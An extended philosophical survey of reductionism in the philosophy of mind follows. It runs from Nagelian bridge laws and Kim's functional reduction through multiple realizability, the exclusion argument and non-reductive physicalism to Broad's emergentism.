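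Even a good reduction of this kind might not support physicalism. Nagel expected a future reduction of headaches to state the physical conditions under which they occur "as a matter of sheer contingent fact". A property dualist who accepts laws linking brain states to pains could use them as bridge laws and derive the psychology of pain from neuroscience. To rule out dualism, the bridge laws must state identities, not just correlations. Nagel wrote in 1970 that some bridge laws do state identities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* notes.

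### Deriving a corrected theory

No real gas obeys PV = NkT exactly, because real molecules take up space and attract one another. This is a problem for anyone who says that the law follows from a true theory of molecules, since true premises cannot entail a false conclusion. Kenneth Schaffner answered that scientists derive a corrected version of the higher-level theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original. In *Approaches to Reduction* (1967), he presented a general scheme that included Nagel's account as a special case, and discussed it with reference to optics and genetics.

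For gases, a suitable corrected law is the one named after Johannes van der Waals:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − bN) = NkT

The number a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, and b allows for the space they occupy. When the gas is thin, both corrections are tiny and the old law is nearly right. Galileo's law of falling bodies is also nearly right. He took the acceleration to be constant, but in Newton's theory it is about 0.003 percent smaller 100 metres above the ground.

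It is hard to say how strong the analogy has to be. The philosophers Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle, whose approach is known as "New Wave" reductionism, count a range of cases as reductions, from those where the old theory survives almost intact to those where the new theory replaces it. Ronald Endicott objects that replacement is not reduction, and that what the New Wave says about cases where the old theory mostly survives repeats Nagel's account.

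Nagel himself discussed van der Waals, and said that a reducing theory should "augment or correct" the laws it explains. This is one reason to think that Schaffner amended Nagel's account rather than overturning it. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, go further and argue that Nagel's account is the right analysis of how theories reduce to one another. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, also defends it, though he doubts that "reduction" has a single best meaning.

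Needham disputes the gas example, arguing that once the lower-level theory includes every condition the derivation needs, the temperature of a gas does not reduce to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. This is at least partly right. A gas whose molecules all moved at exactly the same speed would have a mean kinetic energy but, in ordinary thermodynamics, no temperature until collisions had spread the speeds out. So the safe claim is that ε = (3/2)kT holds for a thin gas in equilibrium, and the reduction also needs a mechanical definition of "equilibrium".

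### Smart's appeal to simplicity

The identity theorists were more interested in what sensations are than in how theories relate. Smart pointed out in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) that only distinct things can be correlated. The police can correlate footprints with a burglar, but they can't correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes. So anyone who says sensations are merely correlated with brain processes has accepted that they are something over and above brain processes.

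Smart found it incredible that sensations could be nonphysical. The laws linking them to brains would then have to be basic laws about arrangements of billions of neurons, whereas he expected any new basic laws to be about simple things such as particles. He called such sensations "nomological danglers" because they would hang off the physical world by these strange laws.

Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause sensations but sensations cause nothing physical. He compared the choice to one between ordinary geology and the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse's claim that the Earth was created around 4000 BC with fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can refute Gosse's claim, but it leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained, and scientists reject it because a simpler account is available. Smart thought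 that simplicity counted just as heavily against dualism.

The comparison helps Smart only if there are no good arguments for dualism, as he acknowledged. The objection that worried him most was that we recognize a sensation by how it feels, and this feel may be a non-physical property even if the sensation is a brain process. He replied that a report of a yellowish-orange after-image means roughly "something is going on in me like what goes on when I really see an orange". This is "topic-neutral", meaning it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. His reply requires that people can notice that two things are alike without knowing in what respect, and Smart was not sure that they can.

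### The argument from causal roles

Richard Brandt had objected that the identity theory is not clearly more economical than some kinds of dualism. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), Lewis replied that his argument did not depend on economy. His example was a combination bicycle lock. For such a lock, being unlocked is being in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically makes the lock open when you pull it. If we take the lock apart, we find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which makes the lock open when pulled. It follows, without any appeal to economy, that having its slots lined up is the same state as being unlocked.

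Lewis's argument about the mind has the same form:

1. What makes something a pain, or any other experience, is its causal role, its typical causes and effects. These include physical effects such as wincing.
2. Physical events have only physical explanations, so far as they have explanations at all.
3. Anything non-physical would therefore have no physical effects, and so could not play the role of an experience.
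4. Experiences are therefore physical states, and neural states are the only plausible candidates.

D. M. Armstrong reached a similar view independently at about the same time. The second premise allows for any number of non-physical things, provided they have no effect on physical ones, so it does not assume physicalism.

The first premise comes from behaviourism, the view that to be in pain is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Lewis thought he had kept what was right in behaviourism and dropped the rest. Behaviourists struggle to explain how a perfect actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any, and how a totally paralysed person can be in pain without showing it. Lewis can allow both cases because he defines pain by its typical causes and effects, which can include other experiences.

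The argument is valid, but a dualist about consciousness will reject the first premise. Epiphenomenalists think that pain causes no behaviour, and Lewis has to say that they are contradicting themselves. That seems too strong. They may be wrong, but their claim does not sound contradictory in the way that "some bachelors are married" does. Lewis supported the premise, without offering a proof, mainly by its success in handling what behaviourism got right.

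### Kim's functional reduction

Kim thought that Nagel's bridge laws assume what most needs explaining. A premise stating that a certain brain state comes with pain doesn't explain why it does. Kim's own model of reduction builds on the kind of argument that Lewis gave, and he said its basic ideas were far from new. The model has three steps, which the gas can illustrate.

1. Define the property by its causal role. Temperature is the quantity that evens out when two bodies stay in contact, and that makes mercury expand and a sealed gas push harder on its container as it rises.
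2. Find what occupies the role. In a thin gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules.
3. Explain how the occupant does its work. In collisions fast molecules tend to lose energy to slow ones, so two gases in contact end up with the same mean kinetic energy. Faster molecules also hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure.

The bridge law is no longer an unexplained premise, because it follows from a definition of temperature and some discoveries about molecules. The factor (3/2)k mostly reflects our choice of units, and since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by giving k an exact value. But it is still a fact about the world that temperature and molecular energy rise together.

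The model works only for properties that have a functional definition. Kim himself came to think that the felt qualities of experience do not have one, so he was not a reductionist about everything.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the result is an identity. Marian David's *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) explains that, on the standard functionalist view, pain is the second-order property of being in some state that plays the pain role, which is not identical with any particular brain state. Lewis answered that "pain" names the state that occupies the role, while "being in pain" expresses the property of having some such state. Similarly, blue may be the colour of someone's socks, but calling something blue does not mean that it matches those socks.

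Multiple realizability suggests that different states occupy the pain role in humans and octopuses. Lewis and Kim respond by reducing human pain and octopus pain separately. In *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, Michael Esfeld and Christian Sachse combine such local reductions with Nagel's model. They divide a higher-level concept into narrower functional concepts, each of which applies to exactly the same things as some physical concept.

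### Yudkowsky on levels in the map

In *Excluding the Supernatural* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a version of reductionism on which reality has only one level, though people model it with several because that is convenient for human minds. A physicist can derive Newton's equation for gravity from Einstein's as an approximation for low speeds, but nature does not have one equation for fast things and another for slow ones, joined by a "bridging law". Similarly, on Yudkowsky's view, a Boeing 747 has no fundamental existence apart from its quarks.

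Nagel could have agreed that physicists need bridge laws because of how they have written their theories. But unlike Yudkowsky, he allowed that a bridge law might report a mere correlation. Yudkowsky is closer on that point to Smart and Lewis, who argued that sensations turn out to be brain processes. But they both thought this could have been false, while Yudkowsky suspects that the alternative makes no sense. Unlike Kim, he does not offer a procedure for showing that a particular property reduces.

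His main argument is a challenge to say what we would observe if a 747 existed separately from its quarks. If nobody can answer, he argues, then the idea is ruled out by its own incoherence rather than by evidence. But there seems to be an answer. Suppose that physicists could calculate a 747's stall speed from its quarks, and that real 747s always stalled at some other speed. After checking their work many times, the physicists might conclude that there was a basic law about aeroplanes.

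Yudkowsky anticipates this sort of reply. He says that once we had written down all the rules, the aeroplane law would be one more item in the list of fundamental things, and reality would still have one level. That is true, but it makes the claim that reality has one level very weak. Physicalists need to deny that there are basic laws about aeroplanes or minds, and only evidence can support that denial. Yudkowsky also describes reductionism as "disbelief in fundamentally complicated things". This is a more substantial claim, and our imaginary stalling speeds would count against it.

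### Does reduction eliminate what it reduces?

If pain is identical with a certain brain process, and that process occurs, then pain occurs. This answers people who object that if pain is only a brain process, there isn't really any pain. Nagel wrote that finding the physical conditions for headaches would only explain them, not show them to be illusory. Lewis called himself both a realist and a reductive materialist about the mind.

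Scientists sometimes eliminate things instead of reducing them. They no longer believe in phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, and they explain as mental illness what people once blamed on demons. Whether something is reduced or eliminated depends on how much of the old theory turns out to be true. Temperature was reduced because molecular energy does almost everything that temperature was supposed to do, whereas nothing does most of what phlogiston was supposed to do. Since this is a matter of degree, some cases will be unclear. Paul and Patricia Churchland think that our everyday psychology of beliefs and desires may also be eliminated. If they are right, the reason will be that this psychology is badly mistaken, not that neuroscientists have reduced it.

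A related puzzle is why we say that heat reduces to molecular motion and not the reverse, since if heat is molecular motion, then molecular motion is also heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raphael van Riel answers that the direction comes from our concepts, which are two ways of thinking about one property.

The charge of elimination has more force against local reductions. If human pain is one neural state and octopus pain is another, the two animals may share no single property that makes both wince. The word "pain" and the description of a causal role would apply to both, but two different neural states would cause the wincing. Kim was willing to accept something like this. On this view, every particular pain is as real as before, but pain is no longer a single kind that scientists could study across species.

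## Non-reductive physicalism, or dependence on the physical without identity

Non-reductive physicalists think that properties such as being in pain or being money depend entirely on the physical but are not identical with physical properties. They want to keep a single property of pain that humans and octopuses can share, which Kim was willing to give up. According to *The Non-Reductionist's Troubles with Supervenience* (Francescotti 1998), this had become the dominant view in the philosophy of mind by the late 1990s.

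### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson started from three claims that look inconsistent:

1. Some mental events cause physical events. For example, your decision to wave makes your arm go up.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law connects them. A strict law has no exceptions and no "other things being equal" clause.
3. No strict law connects mental events with physical ones.

Davidson made the claims consistent by arguing that laws connect events only under certain descriptions. A storm reported on a newspaper's front page may have caused a flood reported on page five. No law connects front-page events with page-five events, but scientists can describe the same storm and flood in terms that do appear in a law. Similarly, if your decision makes your arm go up, the decision must have some description that appears in a strict law. The third claim rules out a mental description,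 and Davidson thought that only physics had strict laws, so the decision must have a physical description, which is enough to make it a physical event. He called this view "anomalous monism": all events are physical, but no strict laws govern them under their mental descriptions.

Davidson supported the third claim by considering how we work out what people think. Suppose Ana says that it's going to rain but leaves her umbrella at home. She may have been joking, or she may like getting wet. We choose between these explanations by considering what else she believes and wants, and by assuming that she is mostly rational. Physicists make no such assumption when they measure a mass, so Davidson thought that no strict law could connect mental and physical descriptions. Melnyk (2008), in *Can Physicalism Be Non-Reductive?*, finds this argument too obscure to assess briefly. The argument also doesn't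 show that minds are unusual, because biologists and geologists have few strict laws either.

Kim objects that anomalous monism leaves open how an event's mental and physical properties are related. Knowing that an object is both round and expensive doesn't tell us whether its price depends on its shape. Davidson added supervenience to fill this gap, but supervenience doesn't explain how the mental depends on the physical either.

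Another worry is that mental properties may have no effects. In an example from Fred Dretske, a soprano's singing shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of their pitch and loudness. If strict physical laws cover all causation, perhaps the painfulness of a pain matters as little to your wincing as the meaning of the words does to the glass breaking. Davidson rejected the question of which aspects of an event do the causing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains that, for him, events cause other events, while their "aspects" are just our ways of describing them. This is hard to accept, because it makes sense to ask whether the pitch or the meaning broke the glass.

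### Money, pegs and the word "or"

Putnam raised the objection from multiple realizability against the identity theory in 1967. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor extended it to every science other than physics. He thought that philosophers had confused token physicalism, the claim that every event the sciences describe is a physical event, with the claim that every science reduces to physics. (A token is a single instance of a type, so the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter "a".) Fodor accepted token physicalism and argued that reduction does not follow from it.

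He set out what a reduction would require. Let S₁ and S₂ be terms of a special science such as economics, and P₁ and P₂ be terms of physics. To reduce the law

S₁x → S₂x

we need two bridge laws and a law of physics:

S₁x ⇄ P₁x

S₂x ⇄ P₂x

P₁x → P₂x

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, often stated as "bad money drives out good". The United States made its dimes and quarters mostly of silver until 1964, and then replaced the silver with copper and nickel. A silver quarter and a new one bought the same things, so people spent the new coins and kept the old ones. Within a few years, silver coins had largely disappeared from circulation.

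To reduce this law, physicists would need a physical term that applied to all and only monetary exchanges. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. Fodor accepted that each of these events has a true physical description. He doubted that a description covering all of them would pick out a kind that appears in the laws of physics, any more than "is transported to a distance of less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower" does. If it did, this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". Even then, a bridge law would have to cover every form of money that people could have used but never did.

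Fodor also used this picture to explain why laws in the special sciences have exceptions. Many physical arrangements realize S₁, and physics determines what each leads to. If most lead to something that realizes S₂ but a few do not, S₂ will usually but not always follow S₁, even though the laws of physics have no exceptions.

Putnam gave another argument in 1975 that physics can miss the best explanation. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide fits through the square hole. It doesn't fit through the round one because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner (15/16 × √2). This explanation works whether the peg is wood or steel, provided that peg and board are rigid. Someone could instead calculate the movements of every particle in the peg and board, but Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation,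 if it was one at all, because it would bury the few relevant facts among many irrelevant ones.

In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) replies that people sometimes want a general explanation and sometimes a detailed one. The calculation about particles is longer, but it still explains why this peg did not go through the hole. Rigidity and length are also physical properties, so the peg example shows at most that large-scale physics can be more useful than particle physics. Money is therefore a better example for an anti-reductionist.

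Sober also defends derivations that contain "or". Suppose that S₁ has only two realizers, A₁ and A₂, and that physics implies that A₁ leads to B₁ and A₂ leads to B₂. If B₁ and B₂ both realize S₂, it follows that S₁ leads to S₂. Every step is valid, even if Fodor is right that "A₁ or A₂ leads to B₁ or B₂" is not a law of physics. Sober sees no reason why the word "or" should stop the derivation from being an explanation.

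Sober's reply succeeds against the claim that physics could not explain Gresham's law even in principle, but it does not show that economists could do without the concept of money. Someone who derived the result separately for silver, wampum and cheques might still not notice that in every case people kept whatever they expected to be worth more.

### Is pain like jade?

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses multiple realizability against the people who appeal to it. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose you examine a thousand pieces of jade, find them all green, and then learn that they were all jadeite. You would have no reason to expect nephrite to be green. "All jade is green" cannot be a law, because samples of one mineral are not evidence about the other.

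Kim argued that pain is in the same position if its realizers are as varied as Putnam and Fodor thought. Experiments showing that unpredictable pains make humans anxious would then not be evidence about octopuses. Kim's argument relies on the principle that a particular instance of pain has only the causal powers of the state that realizes it, so pains whose realizers have little in common share few causal powers. Kim concluded that psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes these words in *Emergence Unscathed* in order to reject them. Kim's local reductions are based on the same reasoning.

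Fodor answered in 1997 that jade is a bad comparison. All that jadeite and nephrite have in common as jade is that people call both "jade", whereas things with the same function may behave alike for a reason. An economist who has studied only cash sales can reasonably expect higher prices to put off people who pay by card. The law carries over because both kinds of customer have limited funds and other things to buy.

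Temperature is another difficulty for Kim. The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature and obeys the laws of thermodynamics, as a gas does, but it contains no molecules whose mean kinetic energy could be that temperature. A reductionist can reply that physicists have a more abstract definition of temperature, based on energy and entropy, that covers both. But then physically different things can share a scientifically respectable property, which Kim denied in the case of pain. Whether pain is more like jade or temperature seems to be an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how similarly octopuses and humans respond to injury.

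### How common is multiple realization?

Philosophers long treated multiple realization as obvious, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that some reductionists have recently questioned whether it occurs. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), argue that it is much rarer than people assume. A red corkscrew and a blue one differ physically, but they don't count as two realizations because they pull corks the same way. A lever corkscrew and one that uses air pressure do count, because they pull corks in different ways.

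By this standard, someone who cites octopuses has to show that octopuses and humans have the same kind of mental state and that their nervous systems produce it in relevantly different ways. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had complained in 1999 that philosophers make this look too easy by describing mental states very broadly and brains in fine detail. Octopus hunger and human hunger are the same if "hunger" just means a state that leads an animal to look for food. But the two animals look for different food in different ways, so a more detailed psychology might count their states as different too.

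Evidence from injured or altered brains is also less clear than it looks. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerves in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The grown ferrets responded to lights that only this part of the brain could detect, which looks like vision with a different realizer. But the rewired region had also developed cells tuned to the angles of lines, as the normal visual region does, so it may have supported vision by becoming more like ordinary visual cortex.

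These doubts make it harder to refute the identity theory by appealing to actual biology, but they have less force against the claim that multiple realization is possible. Melnyk points out that if anything could be in pain without a certain neural state, then pain is not identical with that state, even if no such creature exists. Identity theorists can deny that this is possible, just as chemists deny that there could be water without H₂O. The doubts hardly affect Fodor's example, since coins and cheques clearly function as money in different ways.

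### What to add to supervenience

Non-reductive physicalists generally accept that supervenience is not enough for physicalism, and they have proposed three relations that might explain supervenience: functional realization, shared causal powers, and grounding.

Melnyk's account of realization is the most detailed. He defines a functional state as the state of being in some state or other that meets a certain specification. For a car engine, being on means being in some state that explains why the car moves when it is in gear, the brakes are off and someone presses the gas pedal. A physical state physically realizes this functional state if it meets the specification solely because of the laws of physics and other physical conditions. The specification need not be discoverable a priori.

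If pain is a functional state, realization would explain why it supervenes on the physical. But realization gives no reason to think that the felt quality of pain is functional. Francescotti (2014), in *Physicalism and the Mind*, adds that mental states can also realize physical ones. For example, being in some state that raises your pulse seems to be a physical property, and fear might realize it. If so, the fact that one thing realizes another does not by itself show that the realizer is more basic.

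Sydney Shoemaker's account drops the requirement that mental properties be functional. A physical property realizes a mental property, he proposed, when the mental property's causal powers are a subset of the physical one's. Colours illustrate the idea. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and that one detector beeps only at scarlet and another only at crimson:

- Scarlet has the powers {make the pigeon peck, set off the scarlet detector}.
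- Crimson has the powers {make the pigeon peck, set off the crimson detector}.
- Red has only the power {make the pigeon peck}.

Red is therefore a different property from scarlet, and both scarlet and crimson realize it. If a property is nothing more than its causal powers, anything scarlet has everything it needs to be red. The account does not explain why a brain state's causal powers should include those of pain. If pain also has a felt quality beyond its causal powers, the account does not explain that either.

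Grounding has the direction that supervenience lacks, but it raises a question about the grounding facts. Suppose brain state B grounds your pain. What grounds the fact that B grounds your pain? If nothing does, then a basic fact about the world involves pain, and physicalism seems to be false.

Shamik Dasgupta answered in 2014 that some facts are not the sort of thing that could have a ground, just as definitions are not the sort of thing that could be proved. His main example is facts about what it is to be something. A conference is taking place partly because people are behaving in certain ways, and partly because behaving in those ways is what it is for there to be a conference. It makes little sense to ask what grounds the second fact. Physicalism then requires that the physical facts, together with facts of this sort, ground everything else. For pain, this requires a true account of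 what pain is that links it to brains or behaviour, which Dasgupta's proposal does not supply.

In 2017, Jonathan Schaffer argued instead that explanatory gaps are everywhere. Even the step from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, suitably bonded, to a water molecule requires a principle about when parts make up a whole. On his view, such principles link the levels of nature much as laws of nature link earlier events to later ones, so a principle linking brains to consciousness would not be unusual. But a dualist like Chalmers also believes in basic principles linking brains to consciousness, and calls them laws. Although Schaffer can say that a grounded pain, unlike the dualist's, is not a further basic ingredient of the world, the two answers are about equally informative as to why brains give rise to pain.

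Jessica Wilson objects that grounding is too general to be useful here. Philosophers who disagree about whether pain is identical with a brain state, realized by it, or made up of it can all agree that the brain state grounds the pain. To learn what they disagree about, we have to ask about those more specific relations.

### The exclusion argument

The pain of a sprained ankle can make you open the freezer to look for an ice pack, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*. Kim argued that non-reductive physicalists can't make sense of this. In a simple version of his argument, five claims cannot all be true:

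1. The pain causes your arm to move towards the freezer.
2. The movement of your arm has a sufficient physical cause at the time of the pain, namely a brain state. (This follows from causal closure.)
3. The pain is not identical with that brain state or with anything else physical.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit someone's heart at once.
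5. Actions are not overdetermined every time someone acts for a mental reason.

Kim rejected the third claim. According to *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, someone who keeps that claim has to say either that the arm's movement lacks a sufficient physical cause, which is not physicalism, or that the pain did not cause the movement.

One popular reply is that mental and physical causes have different effects. On this view, the brain state causes your arm to move, while the pain causes your action of looking for ice. Kim answered that to bring about something that depends on a physical base, you have to bring about a suitable base. For example, you relieve a headache by taking an aspirin, which changes the state of your body. So if your pain causes you to look for ice, it must also cause some physical movement, and the conflict between mental and physical causes returns.

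Another reply is that the argument proves too much, since it seems to apply equally to genes, money and baseballs. Kim answered that a baseball has causal powers that none of its particles has. A ball weighing about 145 grams can break a window, and having that mass is a physical property of the whole ball. He thought the argument applied only to second-order properties, such as being in some state that plays the pain role, which belong to the same thing as their realizers. This answer works for baseballs, but it works less well for money and genes, because people usually define them by what they do.

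Tiehen's *Explaining Causal Closure* asks why causal closure is true. If every event is physical, then physical events have no non-physical causes simply because there are no non-physical events. But this explanation makes closure a poor argument against dualism. In the same way, every event in 2003 with a cause had a cause other than the Kansas City Royals' victory in that year's World Series, because they didn't win, but it would be absurd to use this to prove that they didn't win. Tiehen directs the argument at reductive physicalists. Someone who thinks that mental events are not physical events can't give the same explanation, and will presumably say that closure holds because physical events realize all the others.

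### Yablo, Shoemaker and Bennett

Most non-reductive physicalists accept the first three claims and reject one of the last two, or deny that pain and its realizer are "distinct" in the sense the fourth claim requires.

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that pain is related to a brain state as red is to scarlet. When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle, nobody thinks that red and scarlet are competing causes. If anything, red is the better candidate, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yablo thought that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with no unnecessary detail. If you would have reached for the ice whichever neural state had realized your pain, then the pain is proportional to your reaching, and the particular neural state is too specific.

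Yablo's account of proportion is attractive whether or not the comparison with colours holds, but the comparison is doubtful. Scarlet and crimson differ in colour, so they are two ways of being red. The neural states of a human and an octopus in equal pain would differ in chemistry and wiring, which are not obviously ways of being painful.

Shoemaker's reply uses his subset account. If a firing squad kills a man and only Jones's bullet hits him, both the squad's volley and Jones's shot caused the death. They did not overdetermine it, because the shot was part of the volley. Similarly, a pain and the brain state that realizes it both make your arm move, because the powers of the pain are among the powers of the brain state. This solves the problem if the subset account is true. It also brings Shoemaker closer to reductionism, since every power of the pain is a power of something physical.

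Karen Bennett proposed a test for overdetermination in 2003. If two bullets overdetermine a death, the victim would still have died if either bullet had hit without the other. Applied to pain and its physical realizer, the test asks whether your arm would still have moved if the brain state had occurred without the pain. Non-reductive physicalists think that, given the rest of the physical conditions, the brain state could not have occurred without the pain. The claim that your arm would still have moved is then only vacuously true, so the pain and the brain state do not overdetermine the movement. A property dualist thinks the brain state could have occurred without the pain, and so still faces the problem of overdetermination.

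Bennett's reply shows that non-reductive physicalists are not committed to the kind of overdetermination that occurs when two bullets each suffice to kill someone. But the reply depends entirely on the claim that the physical state necessitates the pain, so a dualist who accepts that claim can pass the test just as easily. The reply also leaves open what the pain contributes.

In *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, Kroedel (2019) offers a simple account of that contribution. If your arm would not have moved without the pain, the pain was a cause of the movement, and nothing more is required. The fourth claim in Kim's argument is then false, because your arm's movement can depend on both the pain and its realizer. Kroedel acknowledges that the principle also implies that some odd higher-level properties are causes. The account will not satisfy someone who thinks causes produce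 their effects and don't just make a difference to them.

One can also accept Kim's conclusion but deny that it matters, as Unstable Ontology's June 2026 blog post *Mental causation is not load-bearing* does. If minds have no physical effects, it seems mysterious why they evolved and why what people say about their experiences is ever accurate. The post argues that "intelligible supervenience" removes the mystery without mental causation. Supervenience is intelligible when we can see why the lower-level facts bring the higher-level ones with them, as we can with a computer's hardware and software. In the game Minecraft, monsters called creepers blow up buildings. A physicalist could say that only the hardware really causes anything, but we would still understand why buildings disappear when creepers explode and why players believe that creepers are responsible.

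The post also argues that mental causation would not be enough to explain why your reports of your own experience are accurate. Russellian monists think that physics describes only the structure of matter, and that matter's hidden intrinsic nature gives rise to consciousness. This view can give experience a causal role, but it also allows for someone physically identical to you who has no colour experience and still talks about colours exactly as you do.

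This is a good argument that intelligible supervenience does more than causation to explain accurate reports. It is less convincing as a reason to give up mental causation, since people also want to know whether they ever do anything because of what they want. It helps least with the felt quality of experience, where many philosophers think intelligible supervenience is missing. The post accepts that this worry remains and suggests that it may be better to explain why people believe in such qualities than to find a physical basis for them.

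### Melnyk's dilemma

Melnyk argues that every attempt to state non-reductive physicalism has been either not physicalist or reductive. Davidson's identities between events are too weak for physicalism because they leave open how mental properties relate to physical ones. If we instead think of an event as something's having a property, it is hard to see how a mental event could be a physical event unless the two properties were the same. Supervenience is also too weak, because it could be a brute connection.

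Realization is strong enough for physicalism, but Melnyk thinks that it is reductive. His reasoning applies to pain as follows:

1. Being in pain is being in some state or other that meets a specification S.
2. Your brain is in physical state P.
3. P meets S solely because of the laws of physics and other physical conditions.
4. Therefore you are in pain.

Apart from the first line, which states what pain is, every premise concerns physical conditions and laws. So physics can in principle explain why you are in pain, even though being in pain is not identical with being in P. Melnyk considers this enough for reduction because he thinks the point of a reduction is to explain one range of phenomena entirely in terms of another.

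Derk Pereboom tries to avoid this result by claiming that mental states have irreducibly mental causal powers, which physical powers wholly constitute. He compares a mental state to a ball-piston engine, which needs parts with certain shapes and rigidities but not any particular material. Melnyk replies that "having parts arranged like this" is just another specification for physical states to meet, so the engine is one more case of realization. If Pereboom means the same about mental powers, physics can in principle explain them too; otherwise, he hasn't yet explained why they are physical.

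Francescotti's 1998 paper raises a related problem for functionalists. The neural event that is now your belief that koalas make good pets could have been a desire to visit Milan if it had been connected differently to your other neural events. So the pattern of connections guarantees the belief. Francescotti argues that if the mental supervenes on the physical, this pattern must count as physical. But everyone who has the belief has the pattern, so a physical property would match the mental one exactly after all. This conclusion seems avoidable, because the complete physical state of your brain and surroundings, together with the laws of physics, also guarantees the belief, and someone else could have the belief without being in that state.

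The best answer to Melnyk is to accept most of what he says. Realization physicalists can still deny the claim Fodor attacked, that every kind in the special sciences matches a kind in physics. They can also deny that pain is identical with any neural state. Melnyk himself says that realization physicalism is non-reductive if reduction requires identity with something physical, though he doubts that reduction requires this. His argument also doesn't make psychology redundant in practice. A stray baseball still explains why a window broke, even if a physicist could in principle explain it by describing the particles. But non-reductive physicalists do have to give up the idea that mental facts have no explanation in physical terms even in principle. Davidson's followers may be reluctant to give it up, but economists don't need it to use Gresham's law.

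## Emergence and patchwork laws, or views on which physics does not fix everything

Physicalists of both kinds think that the physical facts fix everything else. Emergentists disagree. They accept that everything in nature consists of the same particles, but they think that some arrangements of particles have properties that the laws of physics don't account for. Nancy Cartwright questions whether the laws of physics hold everywhere.

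### Broad's archangel

Emergentism goes back to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843), and its best-known statement is C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Broad suggested that a living body might contain nothing but chemicals and still do things that nobody could work out from how those chemicals behave elsewhere. He was looking for an alternative both to mechanists, who thought that biologists could in theory deduce everything a living body does from its structure and chemistry, and to vitalists who thought that living things contained an extra ingredient, an "entelechy".

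Broad defined emergence for a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. A property of the whole is emergent if every such whole has it, but nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C alone or in other arrangements. The behaviour of a clock is not emergent, because someone who had never seen a clock could predict it from the clock's construction and what they had learned about springs and wheels in other machines. Silver chloride seemed different to Broad because, as far as anyone knew, chemists could learn its properties only by studying samples of it.

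Broad thought that the clock's behaviour follows from its parts only when we add a law about how the parts act in combination, and that we learn such laws from experience. If one tap delivers three litres a minute and another delivers five, it doesn't follow logically that together they deliver eight, because they might share a pipe. In mechanics, one simple law for combining forces works for wholes of every kind, but Broad knew of no such general law in chemistry. He said that the laws of motion and the laws of chemistry both come from experience and differ in how widely they apply. Later critics therefore seem unfair when they complain that he had no reason to treat only the laws of motion as knowable without experience.

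Broad called the extra laws "trans-ordinal", because they connect one order of complexity with the next. For example, a trans-ordinal law might say that bodies with a certain chemical makeup can reproduce. He saw nothing unscientific in this. Once biologists had discovered such a law, they could use it to make predictions, as they could with any other law.

Broad then imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see atoms. If chemical properties are emergent, even the archangel has to examine silver chloride to learn its properties. If they are not, the archangel can work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia and that ammonia dissolves easily in water. But Broad thought that even then the archangel could predict how ammonia changes the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves, but not that anyone would smell anything or what the smell would be like. He concluded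 that the laws about smells and colours must be emergent, even if the laws of chemistry turn out not to be.

Broad also wrote that silver and chlorine "completely" determine the properties of silver chloride, meaning that the same ingredients in the same arrangement always give the same result. As Howell points out, an emergentist can accept that supervenience holds with nomological necessity, but not that it holds with the metaphysical necessity physicalism requires, since other possible worlds might lack the trans-ordinal law.

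### What quantum mechanics explained

Chemistry was Broad's most plausible example, but quantum mechanics soon undermined it. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the theory to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that discoveries like this one brought down British emergentism. He read the emergentists as believing in "configurational forces", which act only when particles form certain complex arrangements, and he thought this idea was coherent but false. Butterfield agrees that physicists need only forces between pairs of particles, however many particles there are. In the 1970s the physicist Anthony Leggett suspected that superfluid helium would require something more, but found that it did not.

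Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute McLaughlin's history. They found no evidence that anyone in the 1920s or 1930s thought quantum mechanics had refuted emergentism. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer think philosophical criticism caused emergentism's decline. Stephen Pepper, for example, argued in 1926 that emergent properties must either reduce to physical ones or be separate from them in the way dualists claim.

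They may well be right about why emergentism went out of fashion, but they do not dispute McLaughlin's claim that it is false. Bohr's remark about life is also much less persuasive now that biologists can explain in chemical terms how cells copy DNA.

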